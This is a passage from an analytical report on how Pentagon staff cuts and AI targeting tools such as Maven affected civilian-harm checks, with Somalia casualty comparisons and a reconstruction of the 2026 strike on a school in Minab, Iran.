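| One person | 43 seconds each | about 30 minutes each |

These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody takes a break or a day off and that only one person looks at each target. Central Command's civilian-harm team did shrink from ten people to one, but there is no public evidence that it ever reviewed every target. Intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers also do their own checks.

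Staff had prepared much of the first day's target list for Iran well in advance, so a lack of time on 28 February can't fully explain an error on it. It is more useful to ask how many people were checking the list in the preceding months, when there was time to order a new photograph. Preparing early also has a weakness, because a check made six weeks before a strike misses anything that changes afterwards.

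Reviewers are short of time again once the prepared list of targets runs out. At the war's later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, one reviewer would have had between 1.4 and 2.4 minutes for each target if all of them had been new.

The sum also leaves out differences in skill between reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, has said that targeting declined as a career for two decades. If he is right, part of the shortage began long before Hegseth, and a command that loses its civilian-harm advisers may have no experienced target specialists to take over from them. The 2022 plan was supposed to create career tracks for people who study the civilian environment, but the armed forces had not finished creating them when the programme stalled.

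### The Joint Staff's planners

Two successive directors for strategy, plans and policy, a post known as the J5, have left the Joint Staff early. The J5's staff draws up and coordinates military plans with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. Each director was removed or retired, but the post still exists.

Lieutenant General Joseph McGee left in October 2025 after less than 18 months. CNN reported that he had pushed back against Hegseth and Caine over Russia, Ukraine and military strikes in the Caribbean. *Army 3-star general retires early from Pentagon role as shake-ups continue* (Schogol, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, disputed that account and said only that McGee was retiring. According to an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH as *A top general pushed out at Pentagon’s Joint Staff* (2026), the Biden administration had nominated McGee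 for another senior post, the Trump administration did not renominate him, and no other job was open at his rank. Both accounts could be true, since the administration may have declined to renominate him because of the disagreements.

His successor, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, served 11 months before Hegseth fired him in late October 2026, at first without giving a reason. An anonymous Pentagon official then said that Sylvia was under investigation for sharing classified information about the Iran war, the war in Ukraine and other topics with journalists, and that he had failed three polygraph tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon accuses newly fired general of leaking sensitive information to the media* (2026). Parnell, without naming Sylvia, said the department had acted to protect sensitive information and had referred the matter to the Justice Department. In November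 the government had not yet charged Sylvia with a crime. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed*, people familiar with the case told The Washington Post that it was unclear whether he had given a reporter any information.

Neither removal has been shown to have affected how anyone checked a target. The anonymous official said Sylvia was not a "central planner" on Iran because Central Command did that work. The Pentagon had an obvious interest in saying this during a war, but the claim fits the normal division of labour. The J5 handles long-term strategy, another directorate deals with current operations, and the command running the campaign develops the targets. Sylvia was also in the post when the war began, so neither departure left the post empty on the day of the Minab strike.

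If officers believe that McGee lost his career for disagreeing with Hegseth, some may be slower to tell a superior that a target needs more work. This indirect effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The cut in generals and admirals

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth confirmed that the armed forces would cut 20% of their generals and admirals by 1 January 2027, double the 10% reduction he had ordered in spring 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) puts the number of posts before the cut at roughly 800, so about 160 would go. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026) reports that about 170 active-duty officers would leave and around 680 would stay, which implies a starting total of about 850.

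The 2025 order calls for a cut in posts, which is separate from the two dozen or so senior officers whom Hegseth and President Trump have fired or pushed into retirement. The cut may affect staff well below the generals. The order did not specify whether the services should abolish a post or give it to someone of lower rank, but Defense One (2025) points out that either choice would reduce the uniformed and civilian staff in each organisation.

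Hegseth has said he wants to free the military from "unnecessary bureaucratic layers". That aim is reasonable in itself, since some targeting approvals have been far too slow. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought there might be some validity to trimming a very top-heavy military, but wanted to see the reasoning first. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, called the cuts a purge that the military would need a generation to recover from.

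The effect on targeting depends on which posts are cut. Cutting a general's post at a training headquarters would leave the checks on targeting unchanged. If the post belongs to someone who approves strikes or runs a command's intelligence staff, its duties have to move to a more senior person with less time or a more junior one with less authority. *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, a month before the deadline, neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say whether they were meeting the 20% goal. It is not yet known how much of the ordered cut the services have made.

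### The top military lawyers

On 21 February 2025, the night Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Navy, Hegseth asked for nominations for new judge advocates general, the officers who lead the legal corps of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Military Times' *Trump fires Joint Chiefs chairman, Navy head in DOD leadership purge* (2025) presented the request as a sign that Hegseth had fired the incumbents, and ProPublica later reported the firings as fact. Hegseth has called military lawyers "roadblocks".

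Each commander's staff judge advocate, rather than the judge advocates general, normally reviews individual targets. The February removals therefore changed the leadership of military lawyers, but no one has shown that they reduced the number who work with targeting staffs. The removals still matter because those lawyers depend on their corps for training and promotion. A captain may hesitate to advise a general against a strike if the people who protected such advice have just lost their jobs.

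Files could show whether this happened. If lawyers at a command questioned or objected to one in 20 proposed targets in 2024 but one in 200 in 2026, an inspector should find out whether the proposals had improved or the lawyers had become less willing to object. The inspector would need to adjust for the type of campaign, since prepared strikes on missile sites raise fewer legal questions than strikes on individuals in a town.

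### The operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. It does not review targets, but its work matters here because target reviewers need to know how far they can trust their equipment, and the people who build or buy a system have reasons to be optimistic about it.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office. He justified it in a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

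Press accounts give different sizes for the cut because they start from different totals. The order reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, a fall of 76%, but many of the 126 posts were vacant. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), 94 people worked there, 82 of them civilians, and the new total was to be 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader. That is a 51% cut in staff. The order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, so working capacity probably fell by more than 51%.

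Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing a GAO audit, says staffing partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. This may not be a recovery, since 30 civilians and 15 military personnel also add up to 45. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021.

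The drop occurred because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times stresses that the audit identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty system reaching troops.

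These accounts contain no evidence tying the cut to the Maven Smart System or any other targeting software. A legislator could check for a connection fairly easily by asking whether Maven was on the office's list in 2024, whether it is there now, and who has since tested it on imagery from Iran.

### The people who oversee military AI

A smaller office, the Responsible AI Division under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, is more directly concerned with targeting software. It is supposed to help the armed forces use AI safely and lawfully. GAO found that in February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete.

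GAO reported these seven posts as vacant and did not say that anyone had been dismissed, but the effect on the work is similar. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being reorganised. The council that brings the services together on these questions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four Pentagon organisations said they had run into problems in that period that more collaboration could have eased. Nothing public connects the vacancies to a particular targeting recommendation. But this office is one of the places where a command might have asked how far to trust a confidence score, and for much of the time it had few people available to answer.

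### The wider civilian workforce

The largest cut was to the Pentagon's civilian workforce, and less is known about it than about the other cuts. The Pentagon had more than 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025, according to GAO (2026), and it eliminated roughly 78,000 of those positions that year, or about 10%. Hegseth presented the cuts as a way to make government more efficient. Federal law bars him from reducing the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. GAO concluded that the department had no plan to review the effects of the reductions, as Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The Pentagon said it was evaluating the findings.

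Most of these jobs presumably had nothing to do with targeting, since the armed forces employ civilians to repair ships, run hospitals and pay salaries. But some civilians do routine work that every later check depends on, such as updating entries in MIDB. The published total does not separate them from the rest. Congress could ask the Defense Intelligence Agency how many people were maintaining target records for Iran in January 2025 and in February 2026, and how many entries they confirmed between those dates.

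## Whether software can replace the missing staff

Software that proposes targets can also look for reasons not to strike them. If it does this well, a command may need fewer people to check its targets. The makers and users of several such tools report large savings in time and labour, but they have published very little about how many civilian sites the tools find.

### The case for substitution

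Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that targeting mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, citing the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and an American aircraft's 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. AI can process more information than people can, may notice patterns they miss, and does not need sleep.

Much of target checking is comparing records, which suits computers. A program could compare 1,000 target entries with public maps, business directories and recent satellite images overnight, and repeat the check a week later. Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error behind the Minab strike, because a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school.

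The technology probably could have found it. But Semafor also reports that the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets. Reviewers typically sent a fixed site for automated image comparison only if they had noticed an anomaly. The program can catch what people overlook only if it also examines targets that nobody finds suspicious.

Some researchers made the case for such tools well before the Iran war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a paper from the research organisation CNA, drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen and elsewhere to identify problems that AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. A program that compared the pilot's aim point with the reported positions of those forces might have prevented the attack. Lawfare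 argued after Minab that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and blamed a deeply flawed target-selection process.

### Checks built into the targeting software

Palantir demonstrated a tool called Collateral Concern Check in June 2025, eight months before the Minab strike. It searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It always uses the global no-strike list, and the command can add other data, such as phone locations, social media videos and reports from aid groups. Staff would struggle to read such material in time without software. A related program marks possible civilians on the screen for an officer to confirm or reject.

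The command's choice of settings affects what the check finds. If a command searches only a no-strike list that omits a school, the tool will miss it, but the file will still record a completed check. An inspector should therefore ask for the settings as well as the result. There seems to be no public evidence of whether Central Command ran this check on its targets in Iran.

Palantir built more tools after the Minab strike came to light. Hindustan Times reports that, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is a good job for software, but Palantir has published no results on how well the tools do it. Palantir disclaims responsibility for finding such faults, but officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff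 had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent records. The new tools make that expectation more reasonable, so staff may be less likely to notice when the tools miss something.

The tools can also compare only the records they can access. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that the 2019 note about the school in Minab was in a system with no link to the targeting database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found a similar problem when they studied ammunition supply and air planning. Getting the data was harder than writing the software, because individual units kept much of the data in their own slides and spreadsheets.

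A good checking tool could greatly reduce the need for staff. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 wrong ones, and the software flags 90% of the wrong targets and 10% of the others. It would flag 18 wrong targets and 98 sound ones, or 116 in all. If a person spends 30 minutes on each, reviewing the flagged targets would take 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Five people on 12-hour shifts could review the flagged targets in one day, whereas reviewing the whole list in a day would take 42 people. But a command with only one civilian-harm adviser would need almost five days to review the flagged targets, and two wrong targets would remain on the list unflagged.

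### The Center's AI assistant

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed its own tools in the year it lost most of its staff. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (Department of War, 2026) describes a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. The layer adds information about civilians to the shared map that targeting, intelligence and planning staff use. The Center sent an artillery targeting specialist to two Army corps exercises to adapt the layer for work with NATO allies, and another specialist adapted it for civilian-harm officers at the combatant commands.

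A defence official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection". This is plausible because a clinic that appears on the map is harder to overlook. But the commands were losing many of the officers the second specialist had adapted the tool for.

The Center also built a prototype AI assistant by adding its guidance on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. An industry partner helped connect the assistant to Maven, and the 18th Airborne Corps tried it in its Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2025. The Department of War reports that the corps's civil affairs staff, who deal with the local population and its institutions, cut by 97% the time they needed to validate information about the civilian environment. Three other corps asked for access to improved versions.

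In the annual report, this concerns information about civilians in the area of operations. The Intercept described it more broadly as a faster way to produce "civilian assessments", which a reader might take to mean investigations of deaths after a strike.

A 97% cut in time would turn ten hours of work into 18 minutes. The annual report does not give the original time or the number of items the staff checked. It also omits how many mistakes they made with and without the assistant, so the figure is evidence of speed, not accuracy. The time saved could still help civilians if staff used it to check more sites, but if the command used it to approve more targets, each target would get no more attention than before.

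Measuring accuracy would not be hard. The organisers of the next exercise could hide 50 known schools and clinics in the data, some under old names, and count how many the staff find with and without the assistant. They should also count the places the assistant wrongly labels as civilian, because staff who see many false warnings will start to ignore them.

The assistant depends on the kind of people it might seem to replace. Specialists wrote the guidance it uses, and civil affairs staff worked with the assistant in the exercise. Nine people may struggle to keep that guidance up to date for the whole military.

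### Claims about how few people are needed

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed a much larger labour saving in a March 2026 interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that in the 2003 Iraq war, 50 to 100 people took six months to plan for about 1,000 targets. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. He added that the technology was making American service members "50 times more productive than the adversary".

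These numbers do not fit together well. Six months is about 26 weeks, so the work in 2003 took between 1,300 and 2,600 person-weeks, or between 1.3 and 2.6 for each target. One person working for two weeks on 2,000 targets spends 0.001 person-weeks on each, which would be a gain of 1,300 to 2,600 times. The figure of 50 may come from comparing 50 people with one and ignoring both the time and the number of targets. Sankar may also have meant a separate comparison with Iran's forces, but he gave no basis for one.

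Someone working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets, too little time to order a new photograph, study it and ask another agency about the building. More probably, one person compiled a list of targets that many others had developed over the years. If so, Sankar was comparing all of the planning in 2003 with only the last part of the planning in 2026.

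The best-known labour comparison, of 20 people with 2,000, has a better source but also needs care. It comes from Probasco, who wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff members. The comparison may therefore count supporting staff for the 2003 cell but not for the corps.

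Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched an exercise in 2023, but her paper gives no data or citation for the comparison. The corps had demonstrated its abilities in exercises, and its commander had judged progress by how efficiently it handled targeting. The 2003 cell, as its name suggests, also dealt with urgent targets. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how many people are needed to keep the records of thousands of fixed sites accurate.

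A command using Maven probably needs far fewer people to gather data, pass a request up the chain of command and send the order to a firing unit. Maven may also prevent some mistakes, since people sometimes make errors when they copy coordinates between systems by hand. But a command that cuts its staff to 20 because of these exercises may also lose the people who would have asked whether a building listed as a barracks was still used as one.

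### Somalia before and after Maven

Savings in labour don't show whether fewer civilians die. Maven's image-recognition models arrived in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using the strikes there that the monitoring group Airwars attributes to US forces. Airwars published the analysis on 18 November 2026, and it also appeared as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

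| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average death toll per strike.

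The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The rounded figures imply that about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before Maven and at least 31 of 153 did afterwards. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The larger number of strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and act on them faster. Attacking more targets can also outweigh an improvement in accuracy. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 2% to 1%, but the command attacks 3,000 targets instead of 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 30.

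Changes in how the United States fought in Somalia are a strong rival explanation, because they would likely have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required American forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that they would harm no civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

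The timing makes it possible to roughly separate the two causes. For about nine months of the "before" period, the looser rules were in force but Maven was not yet in use. If strikes and deaths had already jumped in those months, the rules were probably the main cause. If they jumped only in 2018, Maven becomes a more likely cause. A comparison with a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not used would also help.

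Weak records limit any study of this kind. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The Bureau's work therefore ended before the last year of the "after" period, and the count can change when someone else collects the reports.

Official casualty counts are no substitute for the missing staff. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Yet its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The Intercept (2023) published the military's inquiry into the El Buur strike, which found that staff had followed standard procedures. If the inquiry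 was right, the fault lay in the procedures or the intelligence rather than in disobedience, which fits the explanation based on looser rules.

The greatest obstacle to answering this question is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and, judging by its reply to Airwars about the strike that killed al-Rawi, may not always know. The accuracy of the early models doesn't settle the question either. In unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, they correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

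Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the counts, but even more people might have died under the looser rules without Maven. The effect of AI is also hard to isolate in Gaza, where Israel reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike on a senior Hamas member from one to 15 while using AI to find more targets. The Somalia figures are a good reason to ask the Pentagon for strike-by-strike records, but they are weak evidence for blaming or crediting the software.

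Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company has a new focus on civilian protection and expects a challenge in a divided Washington. Palantir could support its claim by disclosing, with the Pentagon's permission, how often its checks have led a command to remove a civilian site from a target list.

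### The strike near Barisha

An American raid in Syria in October 2019 shows what a detection can lead to. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance was directed there. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press.

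Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

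The software seems to have worked as its makers intended. It found a real vehicle, which could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters. But the detection did not establish who was inside, and if Barakat's account is right, nobody did before the helicopters fired. A program can watch the roads when people are busy elsewhere, and this one did it better than they had. It also gave the commander one more thing to identify in the middle of a raid, so a unit that adds a detector like this needs somebody with time to look at what it finds.

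### Which work still needs people

Software could reasonably take over most of the searching and comparing. It can look for civilian sites around every target, flag entries that nobody has confirmed for years, compare old and new images, and sort incoming reports of harm by place and date. Even before the cuts, staff rarely had time for some of this work. A command that runs these searches on its whole target list could be safer than one with a larger staff and no such tools, provided that people deal with what the searches find.

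Other parts of the work require someone to find information that isn't in any connected system, or to judge whether a source is reliable. During the 2025 strikes on Yemen, the Center advised Central Command on how far it could trust local organisations' reports of civilian harm. It also helped the command prepare to interview a person harmed in an American operation. Software can translate and organise such an interview, but a survivor may not agree to talk to software, and a person still has to decide whom to believe.

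Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI may help militaries improve their record, but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its speed is in tension with thoroughly assessing who lives around a target. Deptula, the retired general, welcomes the tools for limited wars but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, with thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official disagreed, saying speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war. The official has the better argument here, because people could check only a small fraction of that many targets by hand.

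A command could also program Maven to block any target whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year, and the rule would apply regardless of staff fatigue or worries about promotion. But the command would need a way to override the rule in real emergencies, and a commander in a hurry could then use the override in other cases too. A person with enough rank and independence can ask the commander to explain an override and can take the dispute to a higher headquarters. Before the cuts, Central Command had started to bring people into this role by placing red-team and civilian-environment analysts in the targeting process for its earlier strikes on Yemen.

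Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the military built Maven to speed up the path from information to action, but that no equally clear public rule requires it to slow down after grave civilian harm. Congress could require the Pentagon to name an officer for each command who is outside the chain that produces targets. That officer would have to clear every override in writing and could stop the use of a tool after a serious error. The officer would need staff to look into the flags, but the searches described above would keep that staff small.

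## The strike on the school in Minab, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab while children were inside. The strike is the clearest public example of a wrong target getting through the whole American targeting cycle. Several checks could have exposed the mistake, and for most of them the public still doesn't know whether anyone carried them out.

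Satellite images, videos, missile fragments and the victims' names establish what stood on the site, what hit it and roughly how many people died. What happened inside American headquarters is much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation and nearly everyone who has described it spoke anonymously. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026. It spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, and some of its sources took part directly in the internal inquiry, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. These sources are well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check their statements against the target file.

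### A school next to a naval base

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. It was less than 100 yards from the IRGC's naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which cites a satellite analysis by Amnesty International. In those images, a wall between the two appears between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The two analyses are consistent, though satellite photographs can only place a change between one picture and the next.

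The site was soon recognisable as a school. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had its own website and had been online for years, as The Business Standard reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Semafor called the changes in the satellite images subtle, which is a fair description of a new wall but much less so of a painted playground.

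In May 2026 Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school building sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World, *CENTCOM Chief*). UN investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Both statements could be true if Cooper meant the neighbouring base. Cruise missiles would make the base a lawful target, but not the school beside it. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the compound's interior border, so a label meant for the whole compound could easily have covered the school.

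### The 2019 note and the old images

At least one person in American intelligence noticed the changes. In 2019 an analyst examining possible targets in Iran recorded a remark about the site in a tool that had no link to the targeting database. Katrina Manson revealed this in a June 2026 report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times had already reported that the analyst told one other person. The information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

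Routine upkeep of target records should have caught the error at this point. No public account establishes whether the analyst asked anyone to correct the entry, or who should have received the request. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the responsibility probably lay with either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Many DIA analysts work inside Central Command, so each organisation could easily have assumed the other was dealing with the entry.

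The Pentagon later acknowledged the underlying problem when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It wrote that no single system had emerged to connect the many places where targeting happens, and that staff should not rely on local databases.

Targeting officials were also using satellite images that nobody had updated for seven years. The age of the images does not fully explain the error, because seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, when the wall and entrances were complete and a commercial satellite had already photographed the painted playground. Yet NDTV reports that the officials' images did not show the school. The images may have been older or less sharp than the reports suggest, in which case the command needed new ones. Or they may have contained signs of a school that nobody looked at closely, and the command needed people with time to study them. The Pentagon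 could settle the question by releasing the date and resolution of the images.

### What the record said about the building

According to Bloomberg's sources, the database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In March, one person familiar with the strike had told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The UN investigators reported instead that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

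Some of these accounts may be compatible. Airwars (2026) quotes an Iranian news agency as saying that the surrounding complex included a clinic, a car repair shop and a centre that made furniture and household appliances. The "factory" label may therefore have had some basis, though nobody has publicly made that connection. Staff could also have had both an old label and a new report about a commander, and the label would have made the report easier to believe. Officials involved in the inquiry blame the old label, and they presumably saw more of the target file than the UN investigators did.

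The right check depends on which account is correct. An old label should be checked against a recent photograph, while a report that a commander is present needs a second source and some reason to think the commander will still be there when the missile arrives.

### The last days before the war

Semafor's military sources thought the compound was a deliberate target and probably came from a list compiled over decades. Staff added hundreds of other locations in the weeks before the war, and a person familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that it was unclear whether the school was among them. Then negotiations with Iran collapsed and the administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. Berliner Zeitung reports that staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, work that had previously taken weeks or months.

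Formal target vetting, which is optional, was the check best suited to finding the error. Reviewers would have looked at any new imagery and any disagreement about the site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began formal vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three people who knew the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

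It would be more worrying if Central Command had vetted the school and still approved it as a target than if it had chosen to skip vetting, because the check designed to catch this kind of error would have failed. The vetting replies, or their absence from the file, would show which happened. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, saw no excuse in either case for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

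Reviewers should have had another chance to catch the error in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor's sources said that reviewers took a final look at each target, and that a computer compared old and new images if anyone noticed an anomaly. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab. A reviewer who had only an old image and a military label would have had little reason to request it.

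The target also went through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and the forces that fired the missiles. The New Indian Express reports that, according to officials familiar with the inquiry, confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If the people handling the target all relied on the same record, their agreement added almost no evidence that the label was correct.

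Specialists should have estimated the likely harm to civilians, but no estimate is public. It is also unclear who approved the target. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that a three-star commander usually approves targets, though sensitive ones can go higher. Staff would have had little reason to seek higher approval for what appeared to be a routine IRGC facility.

No member of Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. The evidence on this check is fairly clear, unlike the evidence on vetting, though it comes from unnamed officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg linked the missing review both to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

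### What Maven did

Bloomberg's sources said the false label went into Maven along with the records of other possible targets, and that Maven then recommended the site, among others, for the first day. This is the most direct public claim about the software's role in the strike, but it leaves open whether Maven picked the site out of the database and proposed it, or staff had already chosen it and used Maven to rank it and place it in the plan.

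The Washington Post reported in March that Maven suggested and ranked targets, but the report described the campaign as a whole, not this target. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven was involved, and told the newspaper that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list. Both accounts could be right, since a site can be on a list for years and then be chosen for the first day's attack because of a software ranking.

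It is therefore unknown whether Maven first proposed the school, how highly it ranked the site, or whether Claude had any part in targeting it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. AI's role was still unresolved in October. If Maven logs who or what adds each entry to a list, checking that log would resolve most of the question.

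Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Bloomberg could not establish why. The belief was dangerous because an officer who thinks Maven checks the age of every record will take the absence of a warning to mean that the record is current.

CNN's sources said instead that, before the strike, officers ignored the target-development platform's alerts about outdated intelligence. Both accounts can be true if they concern different programs or different staff. If CNN is right, the platform did warn officers, and an investigator would need to know how many alerts they were seeing, because a warning attached to half the targets on a list of 1,000 would be easy to ignore.

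Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. Maven may well have worked as designed, since the record was wrong before Maven received it. But software that works as designed can still make an old error more dangerous by putting an unconfirmed record on a strike list within minutes. If Palantir had made clear to users that Maven did not check whether records were current, the staff were at fault for relying on it, but the company shares the blame if its training or sales material suggested otherwise.

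David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command and the CIA, said at a conference on 23 October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is very probably right, because nothing in the reporting suggests that software ordered or carried out the attack, though who made the final decision was never the main uncertainty.

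### The strike and the death toll

When the bombing of Iran began that morning, the school decided to close and staff called parents. Many families had half an hour or less to reach the school. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had started calling parents herself after hearing of strikes in Tehran, and parents collected 14 of her 22 pupils. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which the school's administrators thought would be safer. A missile hit the prayer room and killed them all.

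The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., but several witnesses and families told reporters it happened between about 11:15 and 11:20. The Pentagon's launch records would settle the time.

The best-supported number of missile hits on the school is two. Bloomberg and the UN mission both count two Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Drop Site News also found two direct hits, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*. An Iranian education official reported three attacks on the school, and one father remembered three or four large explosions. Some of the other blasts were probably on the base, since Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long that included the school.

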